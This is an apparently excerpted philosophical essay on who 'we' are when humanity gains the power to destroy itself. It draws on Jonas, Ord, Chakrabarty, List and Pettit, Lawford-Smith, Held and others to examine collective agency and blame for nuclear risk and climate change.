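# Who "we" are when humanity gains the power to destroy itself, and who is responsible

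## What "we" can mean, and what it is to be responsible

Since the first atomic bombs, many writers have claimed that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself, pointing to nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change and, more recently, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. They usually say "we". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice* that "we have the capacity to destroy ourselves". His subject is existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of what humanity could become. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he dated the change to the making of the atomic bomb, when the dangers people posed to themselves first outgrew natural ones such as asteroids. Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology and technology, had made a similar claim nearly half a century earlier. In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility*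 (1972), reprinted in the journal *Social Research* in 1973, he warned that the destruction of the whole by human action had become a real possibility.

"Self-destructive capability" is a convenient name for a power, held somewhere among human beings, to end or permanently ruin human life on a global scale, whether by a decision or by side effects that build up. This definition doesn't specify who holds the power. "We" might be everyone who will ever live, everyone alive today, the governments that own nuclear weapons, or a handful of officers with access to one. Someone judging such a power, such as a historian or a member of a public inquiry, will name different people on each reading, so the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's question, "who is the we?", comes before any question about guilt.

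### The doer in Jonas's lecture

Jonas contrasts the present with most of history, when, he says, human action had a short reach. Farmers ploughed the same earth every year and sailors crossed the same sea, and neither could do lasting harm to the natural order. What people did to one another took effect soon and nearby. "Love thy neighbor" is a rule for that world, where the person acting and the person affected are alive at the same time and deal with each other, and anyone of good will knows enough to follow it. Nobody held a person responsible for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

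According to Jonas, modern technology put an end to this. The effects of human action now spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so people who act later start from a situation that earlier people created without foreseeing it, and past experience helps them little. In the worst case, the accumulated effects destroy the conditions people need to act at all. Jonas concludes that in this new realm of collective action, doer, deed and effect are no longer what they were between neighbours, and that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed".

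Jonas compares his rule with Immanuel Kant's. Kant's test for a private choice was whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. The person choosing only had to imagine this, and Kant did not suppose that one person's choice would lead anyone else to choose likewise. Jonas is worried about cases where many people's actions really do add up, as when millions of people burn coal and oil and together change the climate. He therefore addresses his rule, that the effects of action must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", to public policy and not to private conduct.

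This is enough to show that some harms are collective, in that no single act produces them, but not that a collective produced them in the way that a person writes a letter. Säde Hormio, in *Collective responsibility for climate change*, distinguishes between a collective problem, to which many separate acts add up, and a collective entity that causes the harm or bears responsibility for it. Jonas slips from the first sense to the second when he speaks of actions "of the collective whole", because he does not say who belongs to this whole or how it would decide anything. Daniel Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, finds the same gap across Jonas's work, where society remains an "unnamed space" and human nature gets all the attention. Jonas's account also fits pollution better than bombs, because when somebody orders a nuclear launch there is a doer and a deed in the old sense, however wide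 the effect.

Jonas also changes whom he means by "we" during the lecture. Early on he uses the image of people sawing off the branch they sit on, and adds that the "we" who may fall is "all future mankind". Later he says that the unborn have no lobby and no power, and that by the time they can complain, "we, the culprits" will be gone. Most of the people who may be harmed therefore have no part in causing the harm.

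Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, defines humanity even more broadly, as the hundred billion people who came before, the nearly eight billion alive, and all the generations to come. This definition covers those who have something at stake, but it doesn't identify who is acting now, since neither the dead nor the unborn can act. Ord grants that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but he thinks people may speak of its responsibilities much as they speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. Anders Sandberg (2025) defends this way of speaking in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, and notes that some recent writing on existential risk treats human civilisation as an actor. Whether it is one depends on how human beings are organised, and the way people talk about civilisation is poor evidence of that.

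### Building, keeping, using, adding

The phrase "the power to destroy ourselves" also covers several different things someone might be responsible for, one of which is building the capability. A weapons programme such as the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs for the United States, creates a new power, and most of the people who work on it have little say over what those who later control that power do.

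Keeping the capability is a separate act from creating it. A standing arsenal needs crews, money and maintenance every year. A government that took office decades after the first bomb still decides, if only by passing the budget, to keep the weapons for another year, and it cannot hold the physicists responsible for that decision.

Ord's account of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows how few people can be involved in the decision to use a nuclear weapon. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship was dropping low-explosive depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Moscow had not authorised this. The political officer on board, who held the other half of the firing key, consented, and on any of the other three submarines sent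 to Cuba that would have been enough. But B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who also had to agree. He refused, and talked Savitsky into surfacing. Ord writes that "we" came precariously close to a nuclear strike. That "we" is a fair description of who was in danger, but only three men had a say in whether to fire.

But one torpedo would not have ended human life. Ord fears that the strike would most likely have brought nuclear retaliation and then full-scale war, so American leaders would also have had to give orders before the worst could happen. Even a launch order may be only one of several contributions to the outcome.

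According to Hormio, people and organisations emit greenhouse gases as an unintended but foreseeable side effect of things they do for their own benefit, and the gases build up over decades and centuries and together do harm. Unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody sets out to build this capability or orders its use. Someone investigating climate change who looked for a person in Savitsky's position would find no one, and might wrongly infer that no one was responsible.

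The four charges (building, keeping, using, adding) need separate verdicts, because someone innocent of one may still be answerable for another. The political officer on B-59 may have built nothing, but he agreed to a launch. Arkhipov deserves credit for refusing, but he also commanded a flotilla in which every submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

### What "responsible" means

If Arkhipov had agreed and the torpedo had gone off, Savitsky would have been at least causally responsible for the strike, meaning that he helped to bring it about. Causal responsibility does not imply blame, and a cause does not have to be a person. Hormio points out that a hurricane can cause great damage but nobody can hold it morally responsible, whereas people may have to answer for the poor infrastructure that made the death toll higher.

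Responsibility can also mean blameworthiness, which is deserving blame for something one did or failed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) notes that people who call a group responsible usually mean both that it caused a harm and that it deserves blame. This makes it easy to go from the first claim to the second without arguing for it. The causal claim that human activity is warming the planet has very good evidence behind it, but the claim that humanity is to blame needs a separate argument about what sort of thing humanity is, what it knew and what it could have done.

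Both of these concern the past. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent or repair a harm, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame. Hormio uses the philosopher Henry Shue's example that people should clean up their own mess. They can have this duty because they made the mess, even if making it was not wrong. Other duties depend only on who is in a position to help. A newly elected government may have campaigned against the arsenal it inherits, but it still has to make sure that nobody fires a missile by mistake.

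Of these senses blame is the most demanding. It usually depends on three conditions:

- **Contribution.** The person did something, or failed to do something, that helped to bring the outcome about.
- **Knowledge.** The person knew, or should have known, what the act could lead to.
- **Control.** The person could have acted otherwise.

If the torpedo had gone off, Savitsky would clearly have contributed to the strike, but with poor knowledge and perhaps without full control over himself. The submarine had been hiding deep underwater for days, out of radio contact, and the crew could not tell whether war had already begun. The ventilation had broken, the temperature on board ran from 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, carbon dioxide had reached dangerous levels and some of the crew had fallen unconscious. A fair judge could find that he caused the strike and still hesitate over how much to blame him.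 The judge might also consider the responsibility of whoever sent a vessel built for the Arctic into tropical water with a weapon that, on most of these submarines, two men could fire.

Some philosophers are stricter and require intention. Stephen Sverdlik, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it would be unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend to produce. If he is right, hardly anyone is to blame for climate change, since hardly anyone emits carbon dioxide in order to warm the planet. This seems too lenient. People blame a drunk driver for a death he did not intend because he could have foreseen it and taken a taxi. The encyclopedia words the critics' general assumption more loosely, as a demand for bad intentions "or at least moral faultiness", which could include carelessness.

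On the looser view, knowledge matters a good deal when a harm accumulates, and Jonas thinks that modern power has made knowledge a duty, so that ignorance is no longer an excuse. Control is harder to determine in such cases, because an emitter can usually cut his or her own emissions but cannot, acting alone, stop the total from rising. Philosophers disagree about which of these two facts matters for blame, and the three conditions do not settle the question by themselves.

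### Groups that can decide and groups that cannot

These conditions are easiest to apply to one person, but "we" is a group. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit ask whether companies, churches and states are agents or only collections of individuals that misleadingly appear unified. They conclude that some groups are agents. They think the answer matters in practice because it affects whether such bodies should be held to account as a person would be.

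A group agent is a group organised so that it forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them, as a state or a firm does. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out List and Pettit's conditions for group agency: the group must have internal states that work as beliefs, others that work as desires, and the capacity to process both and act on them.

An unorganised group is a set of people with no procedure for turning their opinions into a group decision. Examples are the bystanders at an accident, the affluent and, on the face of it, humanity. The members may still have much in common, and their separate acts may add up to a large effect.

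The distinction matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility of any kind requires an agent to whom it can belong. Hormio reports wide agreement that organised bodies can have obligations, but much more dispute about whether unorganised ones can. Whether even organised bodies can be blamed is contested. R. S. Downie, a critic discussed in the encyclopedia, argued in 1969 that blame requires a morally faulty decision and that only individuals make such decisions. On his view, blaming a state for its arsenal is at best shorthand for blaming certain people in it. If List and Pettit are right, the state itself may bear some blame, and so may its officials.

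### The order of the questions

Questions about who is responsible for humanity's power to destroy itself are best answered in a fixed order, because each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

1. Who acted? The candidates are humanity as a single agent, some unorganised group, and particular states, firms and people. Without an agent there is no one to blame or excuse.
2. Which organisations and which people within them held the power, and how did the decision pass between them? The answer may differ for building, keeping, using and adding.
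3. How much did each of them contribute?
4. Does anyone drop out? Shares can be so small or so scattered that nobody seems responsible for the whole, and then it is worth checking whether this is a fact about the case or a product of the definition in use.
5. Which excuses hold? "I did not know" and "someone else would have done it" are replies to a charge, so there has to be a definite charge against a definite party before anyone can weigh them.
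6. Who must now prevent the harm? The earlier findings bear on this, since those who made a mess may owe more towards clearing it up. But the duty does not wait for a finding of blame. Somebody has to guard the warheads and cut the emissions even if every person named under the first five questions turns out to have a good excuse.

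## Testing whether humanity acts as one agent

The sentence "humanity has gained the power to destroy itself" can mean three different things. The first is that the actions of billions of people add up to an effect that none of them could produce alone, which measurements can support. The second is that humanity itself judges, chooses and acts, as a state does. Supporting this claim would require looking at how human beings organise themselves. The third is an unstated proposal that people should build institutions that would let humanity act as one, which it cannot do at present. Writers often start with one of these claims and end with another. They usually move from the first to the second, because there is plenty of evidence for the first.

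### The conditions for a group agent

On List and Pettit's account, an agent needs states that work as beliefs, states that work as aims, and the capacity to act on both. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls these conditions representation, motivation and action. The conditions don't mention groups, because a definition written for companies wouldn't show what companies have in common with people and animals. Even a thermostat meets them, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly.

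An oil company meets them easily. Its surveys and accounts record where the oil is and what it costs to extract, its board sets targets for production and profit, and its managers drill, sell and change course when the price falls. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as agents, and List thinks they have to. When a science cannot do without a property, he argues, there are good though not conclusive grounds for thinking that the property is real. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that ascribing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to the members, so that if the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, this just means that most workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, but not about companies. Quinton's account also fails when a committee votes separately on the reasons for a decision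 and so reaches a conclusion that most of its members reject.

States meet the conditions too. A government adopts an intelligence assessment and acts on it even if some of its analysts have doubts. It sets its aims in budgets and war plans, and its armed forces carry them out. Game-theoretic models of the Cold War represent the United States and the Soviet Union as two players, each with objectives and beliefs about what the other will do.

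The United Nations is probably an agent, but a weak one whose powers vary with the subject. The findings its bodies adopt are something like beliefs, and its 1945 Charter gives it aims, beginning with international peace and security. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state, but any of the five permanent members can veto them, and the UN has no troops except those that states lend it. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so the UN can do very little about who may keep them. In 2017, 122 states at a UN conference voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed states, which stayed away. The UN is also not the same as humanity, because its members are states, and a person belongs to it only through a government.

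Humanity does worst on motivation and action. On representation, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, could generously be called the nearest thing humanity has to a belief about the climate. But no body sets aims for everyone. Nearly all human beings want to go on living, but this is a wish that many people happen to share, as Quinton described, rather than an aim of humanity as a group. List gives the example of pedestrians in a town centre whose movements accidentally produce a stampede. They may all have wanted to get home, but the crowd had no aim. As for action, nothing connects the climate reports to what eight billion people do.

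List's argument about explanation leads to the same conclusion. Nuclear deterrence requires at least two players, so it can't be modeled with humanity as the only player. An explanation of the rise in emissions has to include what power companies, governments and households want, and adding a goal for humanity as a whole doesn't improve it.

People sometimes cooperate on a global scale. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they largely did so. List would call this collective action, in which several agents cooperate but each remains a separate agent. The protocol is encouraging evidence that states can solve a shared problem without first merging into a larger agent, but it isn't evidence that humanity acted as one agent.

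According to List, a group can be morally responsible only if it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and let those judgements guide it, and a company or state can have procedures for this if its founders design them well. Humanity has no such procedure, and it also fails more basic tests of agency.

### The species as a geological force

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who asked "who is the we?", made the best-known case for treating the human species as an agent of some kind. His essay appeared in the journal *Critical Inquiry* in 2009, and Eurozine's *The climate of history* is a reprint of it. It has four theses:

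1. Human-caused climate change ends the old separation between natural history and human history. Historians used to treat the natural environment as a backdrop that changed too slowly to matter. Chakrabarty quotes Stalin, who wrote in 1938 that geographical changes of any importance take millions of years.
2. The Anthropocene complicates the history of modern freedom. (This is the name that some scientists proposed for a geological epoch in which humans are a main influence on the planet; geologists voted in 2024 against adopting it formally.) In the 250 years in which people fought for rights and self-rule, they also switched from wood to coal, oil and gas, and Chakrabarty thinks that most modern freedoms have needed a lot of energy.
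3. Historians have to bring together the history of capitalism and the history of the species, because neither is enough to explain the crisis.
4. Combining them tests the limits of historical understanding. Historians understand the past by reconstructing what people experienced, and nobody has the experience of being a species.

The argument depends on the difference between biological and geological agents. Human beings have always been biological agents, both individually and collectively. They became geological agents only when their numbers and technology were great enough to affect the planet itself. Chakrabarty writes that people "stumbled into it", that the change from wood to coal owed a good deal to accident, and that nothing in the nature of the species made it inevitable. He also says that we "never experience ourselves as a species". People live through a particular drought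 or fire and have to infer their collective effect on the planet.

A geological "agent" is something that produces an effect, as a bleaching agent does, which is different from what List means by the word. The political theorist Arias-Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, quotes the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and his colleagues as saying that the geological case for a new epoch would be just as good if volcanoes or a meteorite strike had caused the same changes. A volcano is a geological agent, though it has no beliefs or aims. So the evidence that humans have become a geological force is excellent evidence of the combined effects of many causes, but it doesn't show whether the species decides anything.

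Chakrabarty's two observations, that the change was unintended and that nobody experiences being a species, don't settle whether humanity is an agent either. A company has no experiences but is still an agent on List's test. BP was an agent when it spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, even though it did not intend the spill. The reason to doubt that humanity is an agent is that it never had a procedure by which it could have considered burning coal and decided for or against it.

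Towards the end of the essay, Chakrabarty compares the fear of global warming with the earlier fear of nuclear war, but he distinguishes their causes. Those in power would have started a nuclear war by "a conscious decision", while climate change is an unintended side effect. In this comparison, a few leaders, rather than the species as a whole, would have made the nuclear decision that endangered everyone, so an inquiry into nuclear weapons would start with those leaders and not with "us".

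The contrast is a little overstated. On the submarine B-59, three officers came close to starting a nuclear exchange that no government had decided on. An unintended effect can also be foreseen. Eurozine's text recounts how James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a US Senate committee about global warming in 1988. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". A government that approved new coal plants after such warnings may not have wanted a warmer planet, but it made a conscious decision with a known side effect. Still, no single decision about the climate was comparable to an order to launch nuclear weapons.

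### Who made the fossil economy

Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, object to the Anthropocene narrative, in which the human species rises to power over the rest of the Earth. This narrative traces the burning of fossil fuels to abilities that humans evolved, above all the ability to handle fire. Malm and Hornborg respond that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor upholds it. They argue that inequalities between people are part of the crisis, so an analysis that leaves them out is flawed and hinders efforts to address it.

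The critics are surely right about fire. People everywhere had used it for many thousands of years before anyone ran a factory on coal, so fire can't explain why the change came when and where it did. Blaming humanity as a whole also carries a practical danger. Arias-Maldonado, who doesn't share the critics' conclusion, sums up their worry as "a collective imputation leads to a general exculpation." If everyone is responsible, a coal company is no more to blame than a subsistence farmer.

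This criticism of Chakrabarty is only partly fair. He raised the same objection himself in 2009, asking why "mankind" should include the world's poor, whose carbon footprint is small. He accepted that the richer, mainly Western nations had played a particular historical role in emitting greenhouse gases. He also said he was not resisting the demand of China, India and other developing countries for "common but differentiated responsibility", the principle that all states have duties on climate but not equal ones. But he did not accept that the history of capitalism fully explains the climate crisis. He pointed out that socialist societies burned fossil fuels just as readily, and that the range of temperatures in which people can farm is the same under any economic system.

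But he also wrote in that essay of "a shared catastrophe that we have all fallen into", and said that, unlike in the crises of capitalism, there were "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He cited drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California as evidence. The remark about lifeboats drew most of the criticism. One critic, Jessica Barnes, pointed out that a fire does less damage to a household with insurance, fire protection and a car to flee in.

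Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, stood by the remark. He had never denied that the poor suffer more for now and in the immediate future, he wrote, but meant that the rich cannot escape in the end. The climate may reach an unpredictable tipping point, and runaway warming with mass extinctions would harm the rich too. If the human population collapsed, global capitalism would lose the cheap labour it depends on. Hansen was thinking of American grandchildren when he called his book *Storms of My Grandchildren*. Chakrabarty found it ironic that critics on the left agreed with rich people who expect to buy their way out. He asked why rich nations, which have never been known for altruism, would do anything about the climate if the critics were right.

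"No lifeboats" is a reasonable answer to who will be harmed, and it may also be a good way to persuade a wealthy country to cut its emissions. But it doesn't address Malm and Hornborg's main charge, which is about who caused the harm. Villagers who live downstream of a factory don't become responsible for poisoning the river just because the factory's owner lives there too and falls ill with them.

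Chakrabarty makes one claim about causes in his 2016 reply, which is that "all humans, rich and poor" put pressure on the biosphere, though in different ways and for different reasons. He follows the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account, in which humans rose from the middle of the food chain to the top within the last 100,000 years, much faster than lions or sharks had, so the rest of the ecosystem had no time to adjust. This has some force as a description of what people have done to other species, because it starts long before capitalism. But it replaces the harm that Malm and Hornborg were discussing with a much broader one. People can crowd out other animals for 100,000 years without building a fossil economy, so the account doesn't answer Malm and Hornborg's objection about who built that economy.

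Chakrabarty's better defence is that the two histories belong to different scales. He says one has to zoom in to see injustice between people and zoom out to see what the species has done to the rest of life, and that neither view cancels the other. That seems right for a historian of life on Earth, but someone who has to assign blame needs the closer view, which shows the injustice between people.

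Malm and Hornborg's argument corrects the account of who caused warming, but it doesn't by itself identify a group that can act as one agent. "The rich" and "the West" have contributed far more to warming per person than humanity on average, but they have no more of a procedure for deciding together than humanity has.

### Ord's humanity as a thinking device

In *The Precipice*, Ord openly treats humanity as an agent. He asks whether it shows virtues such as prudence and patience, and compares it to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its wisdom. He also proposes a strategy in which humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there, then takes a long time to reflect on what kind of future would be best, and only then tries to achieve it.

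He asks what humanity would choose if it were a coherent, rational and wise agent, by which he means what people would do if they were all well coordinated and had humanity's long-term interests at heart. He uses this idea as a device for thinking, and does not believe that humanity really is one large person. He argues that the device is useful because ethics is usually about individuals, and so misses things that show up only on the largest scale. He admits that it is an idealisation and that it hides the disagreements between people.

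Economists use a similar device when they imagine a single planner who runs the whole economy. Comparing the real economy with this imaginary planner's choices shows how far it falls short. Similarly, Ord's comparison of humanity to a single person shows that the world spends far less on preventing its own destruction than a prudent person in its position would, but it doesn't show who should spend more.

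The language of virtue causes more trouble, because "imprudent" is normally a criticism of somebody. A teenager who drives too fast could have slowed down. But the world can be in a reckless position without anybody having been reckless in that way. Each nuclear-armed state may keep its weapons because it judges, with some reason, that giving them up alone would be dangerous, and the world is left with thousands of warheads. "Humanity is imprudent" fairly describes that result, but a reader who forgets that Ord's agent is imaginary could easily mistake it for a judgment that someone is to blame.

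### A political subject still to be formed

Arias-Maldonado accepts that humanity cannot at present act as the collective subject that is supposed to deal with the Anthropocene. But he thinks such a subject could come into existence, and that the idea of the species is the best foundation for it. Societies have treated nature very differently, but all of them survive by reshaping their surroundings, first modestly and later on a huge scale, and he regards this as a real shared trait. He thinks inequality doesn't refute it, because the story of the species and the story of capitalism explain different things. He also sees human beings as a community of risk. He borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's line that poverty is hierarchic and smog is democratic, although he grants that the burdens are uneven.

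In *I am uncertain, but We are not*, the political scientist Hamilton (2019) asks "whom or what exactly is this ubiquitous global 'We'", which now supposedly has the scope and scale of the planet (quoted in Arias-Maldonado). Arias-Maldonado also asks whether it includes every human being, and whether anyone should ask them if they feel that it represents them. Descartes was certain that he existed because he was thinking, but Hamilton suggests that in the Anthropocene the new "We" might base its certainty on its actions: "We are, because of what We have done".

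The formula describes well how people come to believe in the agent, but it is a bad inference. Descartes could infer a thinker from his thinking because thinking requires one, whereas an effect on the climate requires only causes, however scattered. Arias-Maldonado nonetheless relies on the formula when he calls humanity a "community of blame" because the species created the new state of the planet. He adds that unequal contributions are for people to settle among themselves when they negotiate, since "the planet does not care". Perhaps it doesn't, but blame is entirely a matter among people. If the unequal shares matter only in the negotiations, then "community of blame" means only that human beings caused the change.

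Arias-Maldonado's proposal doesn't need this step, because one can want a global political subject without holding the species guilty. He quotes a more serious objection from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who calls a universal agent "capable of acting like a single humanity" a dangerous fiction that would be viable only if a worldwide state already backed it. Arias-Maldonado's own evidence tends to support Latour. He cites the *gilets jaunes*, the French protesters whose revolt he reads as solid resistance to climate policy, and he grants that nobody has found a way to create a movement that unites people across all borders. He also knows that the search for a global ruler can lead to proposals like that of the political scientist William Ophuls, who in the 1970s called for a world government with power to coerce states, under the direction of ecological experts.

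Arias-Maldonado and Latour disagree partly about whether a shared sense of agency or shared procedures come first. Arias-Maldonado argues that humanity must come to see itself as an agent before global democratic procedures can start. List's conditions suggest that the procedures matter more. A company becomes an agent when somebody draws up its rules and people begin to follow them, and it can remain one for decades even if many of its employees feel no loyalty to it. A shared sense of being one species might make people more willing to accept common rules, but without those rules it would only be an attitude that many individuals have.

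### What an unorganised humanity is able to do

In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) examines claims that "we" must do something, where "we" means humanity, the affluent or the global community. She loosens the conditions for collective agency that Philip Pettit and David Schweikard proposed in 2006. In her version, somebody, alone or with others, must set up common goals and a procedure for assigning roles. At least two people must intend to take these into account in their own decisions, and somebody must actually assign the roles. Two friends planning a protest could meet these conditions, but humanity still does not, because most people have never agreed to take any common procedure into account in what they do.

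Lawford-Smith argues that this rules out obligations, because nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do. The usual test of an ability is whether the person would succeed if they tried. This test can't be applied to humanity, because it is hard to say what it would mean for humanity to try. She writes that groups like this are not able to act, "although they are made out of things that are able".

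Her point applies directly to the claim that humanity has the power to destroy itself. Some parts of humanity have that power. Two governments, or perhaps only one, could start a large nuclear exchange, and ruinous climate change can happen without anyone deciding to cause it. Humanity therefore needs no common procedure to destroy itself, but it often needs one to hold back, because every nuclear-armed state would have to refrain and enough emitters would have to cut their emissions. Comparing humanity to a man holding a loaded gun is misleading, since the man can also put the gun down.

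Lawford-Smith gives an example of how much harm such a group can do without any common decision. On a hundred consecutive days, a hundred different people each drop litter into a small lake, each with good reason to think that nobody else is doing it. By the last day the fish are dead. Even if we say "the group" killed them, only the individuals could have been told not to litter, and each is responsible for some litter but not for the loss of the fish. The case also counts against Hamilton's formula, because the litterers damaged the lake without becoming a "We". Unlike the litterers, people whose emissions contribute to climate change today know about one another, which may make each of them more culpable but doesn't give them a way of deciding together.

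Sometimes "we must" is harmless shorthand for "each of us must". If a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, "we shouldn't complain" means that each customer shouldn't complain. Similarly, "we should donate" to a charity that needs money for mosquito nets can mean that each of us should, because every donation does some good. But Lawford-Smith thinks that most large problems are more like a heavy car that takes three people to push. If two of them refuse to help, the third has no duty to push alone, because the car won't move. She would have a duty if the others were willing. Lawford-Smith argues that cutting one's own emissions resembles this case because the result depends on what others do.

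A group without a procedure can sometimes still act reliably if its members respond to one another. Lawford-Smith imagines prisoners in a labour camp who are all prepared to die for their freedom. They can't communicate, but a single act of defiance would set off an uprising because everyone shares the aim and knows what to do. This doesn't work for climate change, where people have different tasks and somebody has to assign them. It wouldn't work for disarmament either, because the states involved don't share an aim as the prisoners do.

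She accepts that, on her view, if the worst harms of climate change come about, one may regret the suffering but may not call it avoidable, because no agent had control over the outcome. This seems too strong for nuclear war, since a government that orders a first strike could have refrained. Even for the climate, the largest states had some control over a large part of the outcome. Her conclusion holds only where every agent's control was slight.

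Instead of obligations for humanity, Lawford-Smith proposes that individuals have duties to "collectivise", that is, to take steps towards forming a group that can act. A person can signal that she will cooperate if others do, respond when somebody else makes a start, and try to persuade those who hold back. These duties are justified by the good that such a group could do, so they do not depend on humanity already having an obligation. They also take little effort, and a person can carry them out alone. People who carry them out may still fail to form a group, because even well-meaning people can disagree about aims or about who should lead. Lawford-Smith thinks the prospects are better where there is already some structure, such as a constitution or a way of electing leaders. That is a reason to begin with existing states and international bodies, even though some are weak, rather than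 with eight billion separate people.

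## Judging whether an unorganised group can be responsible

Even if humanity is not an agent, it might be to blame for failing to become one. People blame much smaller groups in this way. When passengers on a train watch a man beat someone to death, others say they should have stopped him, even though they are strangers with no leader and no procedure for making decisions. If that is fair, it might also be fair to blame humanity, or its affluent part, for not organising against nuclear war or climate change.

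### Held's strangers on a train

The American philosopher Virginia Held defended such charges in a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?* Suppose that seven strangers in a subway car watch a man attack another passenger, and none of them gets up. Held, as quoted in Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), says that if two or more of the onlookers had intervened, they would very probably have subdued the attacker without serious injury to themselves. She concludes that we would hold the whole collection morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

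Held reaches this verdict because the need to act is obvious, the passengers know what they are letting happen, and a few of them together would probably have succeeded. As Schmid (2016) explains in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, she takes the knowledge condition from individual responsibility. Someone who throws an explosive through the window of a house is responsible for killing the occupant, even if he didn't know anybody was home. Someone who rings a doorbell that, unknown to him, sets off a bomb is not responsible, because he had no way of finding out. Held thinks a random collection can also know what it is doing, in the sense that we can sometimes say "the passengers knew" without being able to say it of each passenger. She doesn't mean that the collection has a mind of its own.

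In another of Held's cases, several people find a victim whom none of them can save alone, and the victim bleeds to death while they argue about how to help. Held blames the collection for failing to turn itself into an organised group. The helpers had no agreed way of settling their disagreement, but they could have taken a vote or let one person decide. This is the charge that might apply to humanity, because it requires only that the group could have organised itself.

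However, Held's conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, points out that she mentions a further condition, that a responsible party deserves blame, but declines to use it. Anyone who wants to blame the passengers therefore still has to show that they deserve it.

### What each passenger failed to do

Held says that if the collection is responsible for failing to do something, every member is responsible for it too, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid asks what each member could be responsible for failing to do. In his version of the case, the attacker is much stronger than any one passenger. No passenger had a duty to take him on alone, and none could have subdued him alone, so it makes little sense to hold each of them responsible for failing to do either. Each could have said to the others, "let's stop this",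 but a charge of failing to say so would be against seven individuals rather than the collection.

Schmid then imagines a passenger who does everything she can. She calls the police and asks the others for help, but they avoid her eyes, and the victim suffers further injuries before the police board at the next station. The group she was in still failed, but she deserves no blame. This seems right, and it refutes Held's claim that the responsibility always reaches every member.

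Schwenkenbecher thinks that only agents can have duties, so when an unorganised group fails to act, she holds only the individuals responsible. In her example, five passers-by see a car crash. Two of them secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone, so none had an individual duty to save him, but she thinks they had the duty jointly. She compares them to two people who can only dance together but don't become a third dancer by doing so. If the five had stood and watched, each would have been guilty of failing in a joint duty, but the group would not have been guilty of anything.

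Sara Rachel Chant instead drops the requirement that a responsible group be an agent. In her example, as Schmid retells it, three gunmen stand in a circle, each aiming at the next, while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child would live if each man gave up his last sip of water, but whoever lowers his gun may set off the shooting. Chant concludes that none of the men is individually responsible for the child's death, but that the three together are. *On the relation between collective responsibility and collective duties*, an article in *Philosophy*, also defends the claim that groups can be responsible without being agents. Schmid objects that Chant doesn't explain what makes the child's death the three men's own doing. One might also doubt that each man is innocent, since presumably nobody made him draw a gun.

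Schmid himself argues that a failure is ours if we are aware of it together as ours. He adapts a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who got on a bus, saw a shabby man in a mirror and did not realise he was looking at himself. Suppose Mach had seen in the reflection that the man was rudely blocking an old person's way. He would have known that the behaviour was wrong but not that it was his. In the same way, people may know that something terrible is happening without seeing it as something "we" are failing to stop. The passengers on the train do see it that way once one of them has appealed to the rest. Schmid therefore thinks the group failed, but that the blame passes to those who refused.

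### Petersson's weaker standard of agency

Petersson, a philosopher at Lund, agrees with Held that a loose set of people can sometimes be responsible as a group. But he focuses on responsibility that justifies blame, which he thinks always requires an agent that acted knowingly and willingly. Sanctions against a group also fall on its members, so any criterion for identifying the guilty group has to pick out people whom it is fair to blame.

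Petersson therefore rejects a proposal by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who compares collective responsibility to strict liability, the legal rule that someone who causes damage must answer for it regardless of fault. Petersson replies that courts use this rule mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, so the rule doesn't address guilt. Causing harm by omission is also far too easy for it to establish blame. Suppose a man dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people who did not lift it, including two who had never heard of the accident, was causally involved in his death. Similarly, the claim that humanity "let" the climate warm may be true as a statement about causes, but it includes everyone and so doesn't identify who is to blame.

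Petersson's alternative is a standard of agency weak enough for strangers to meet. The members don't need a decision procedure. But they must think of the group as something that could produce an effect, and this thought must help to explain what they do or fail to do. He calls such a group a "unit of causal agency", where "agency" has the thin sense in which an acid acts on a metal. He applies the standard to three versions of the girder case, in which you and I are the only people who know about the accident:

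- We have no way of communicating. Then nobody is to blame, even though the two of us could have lifted the girder.
- One of us refuses to think about what we could do together. Then that person is individually to blame for what follows from refusing.
- We both want to lift, but we argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the man dies. Then the two of us may be responsible as a group.

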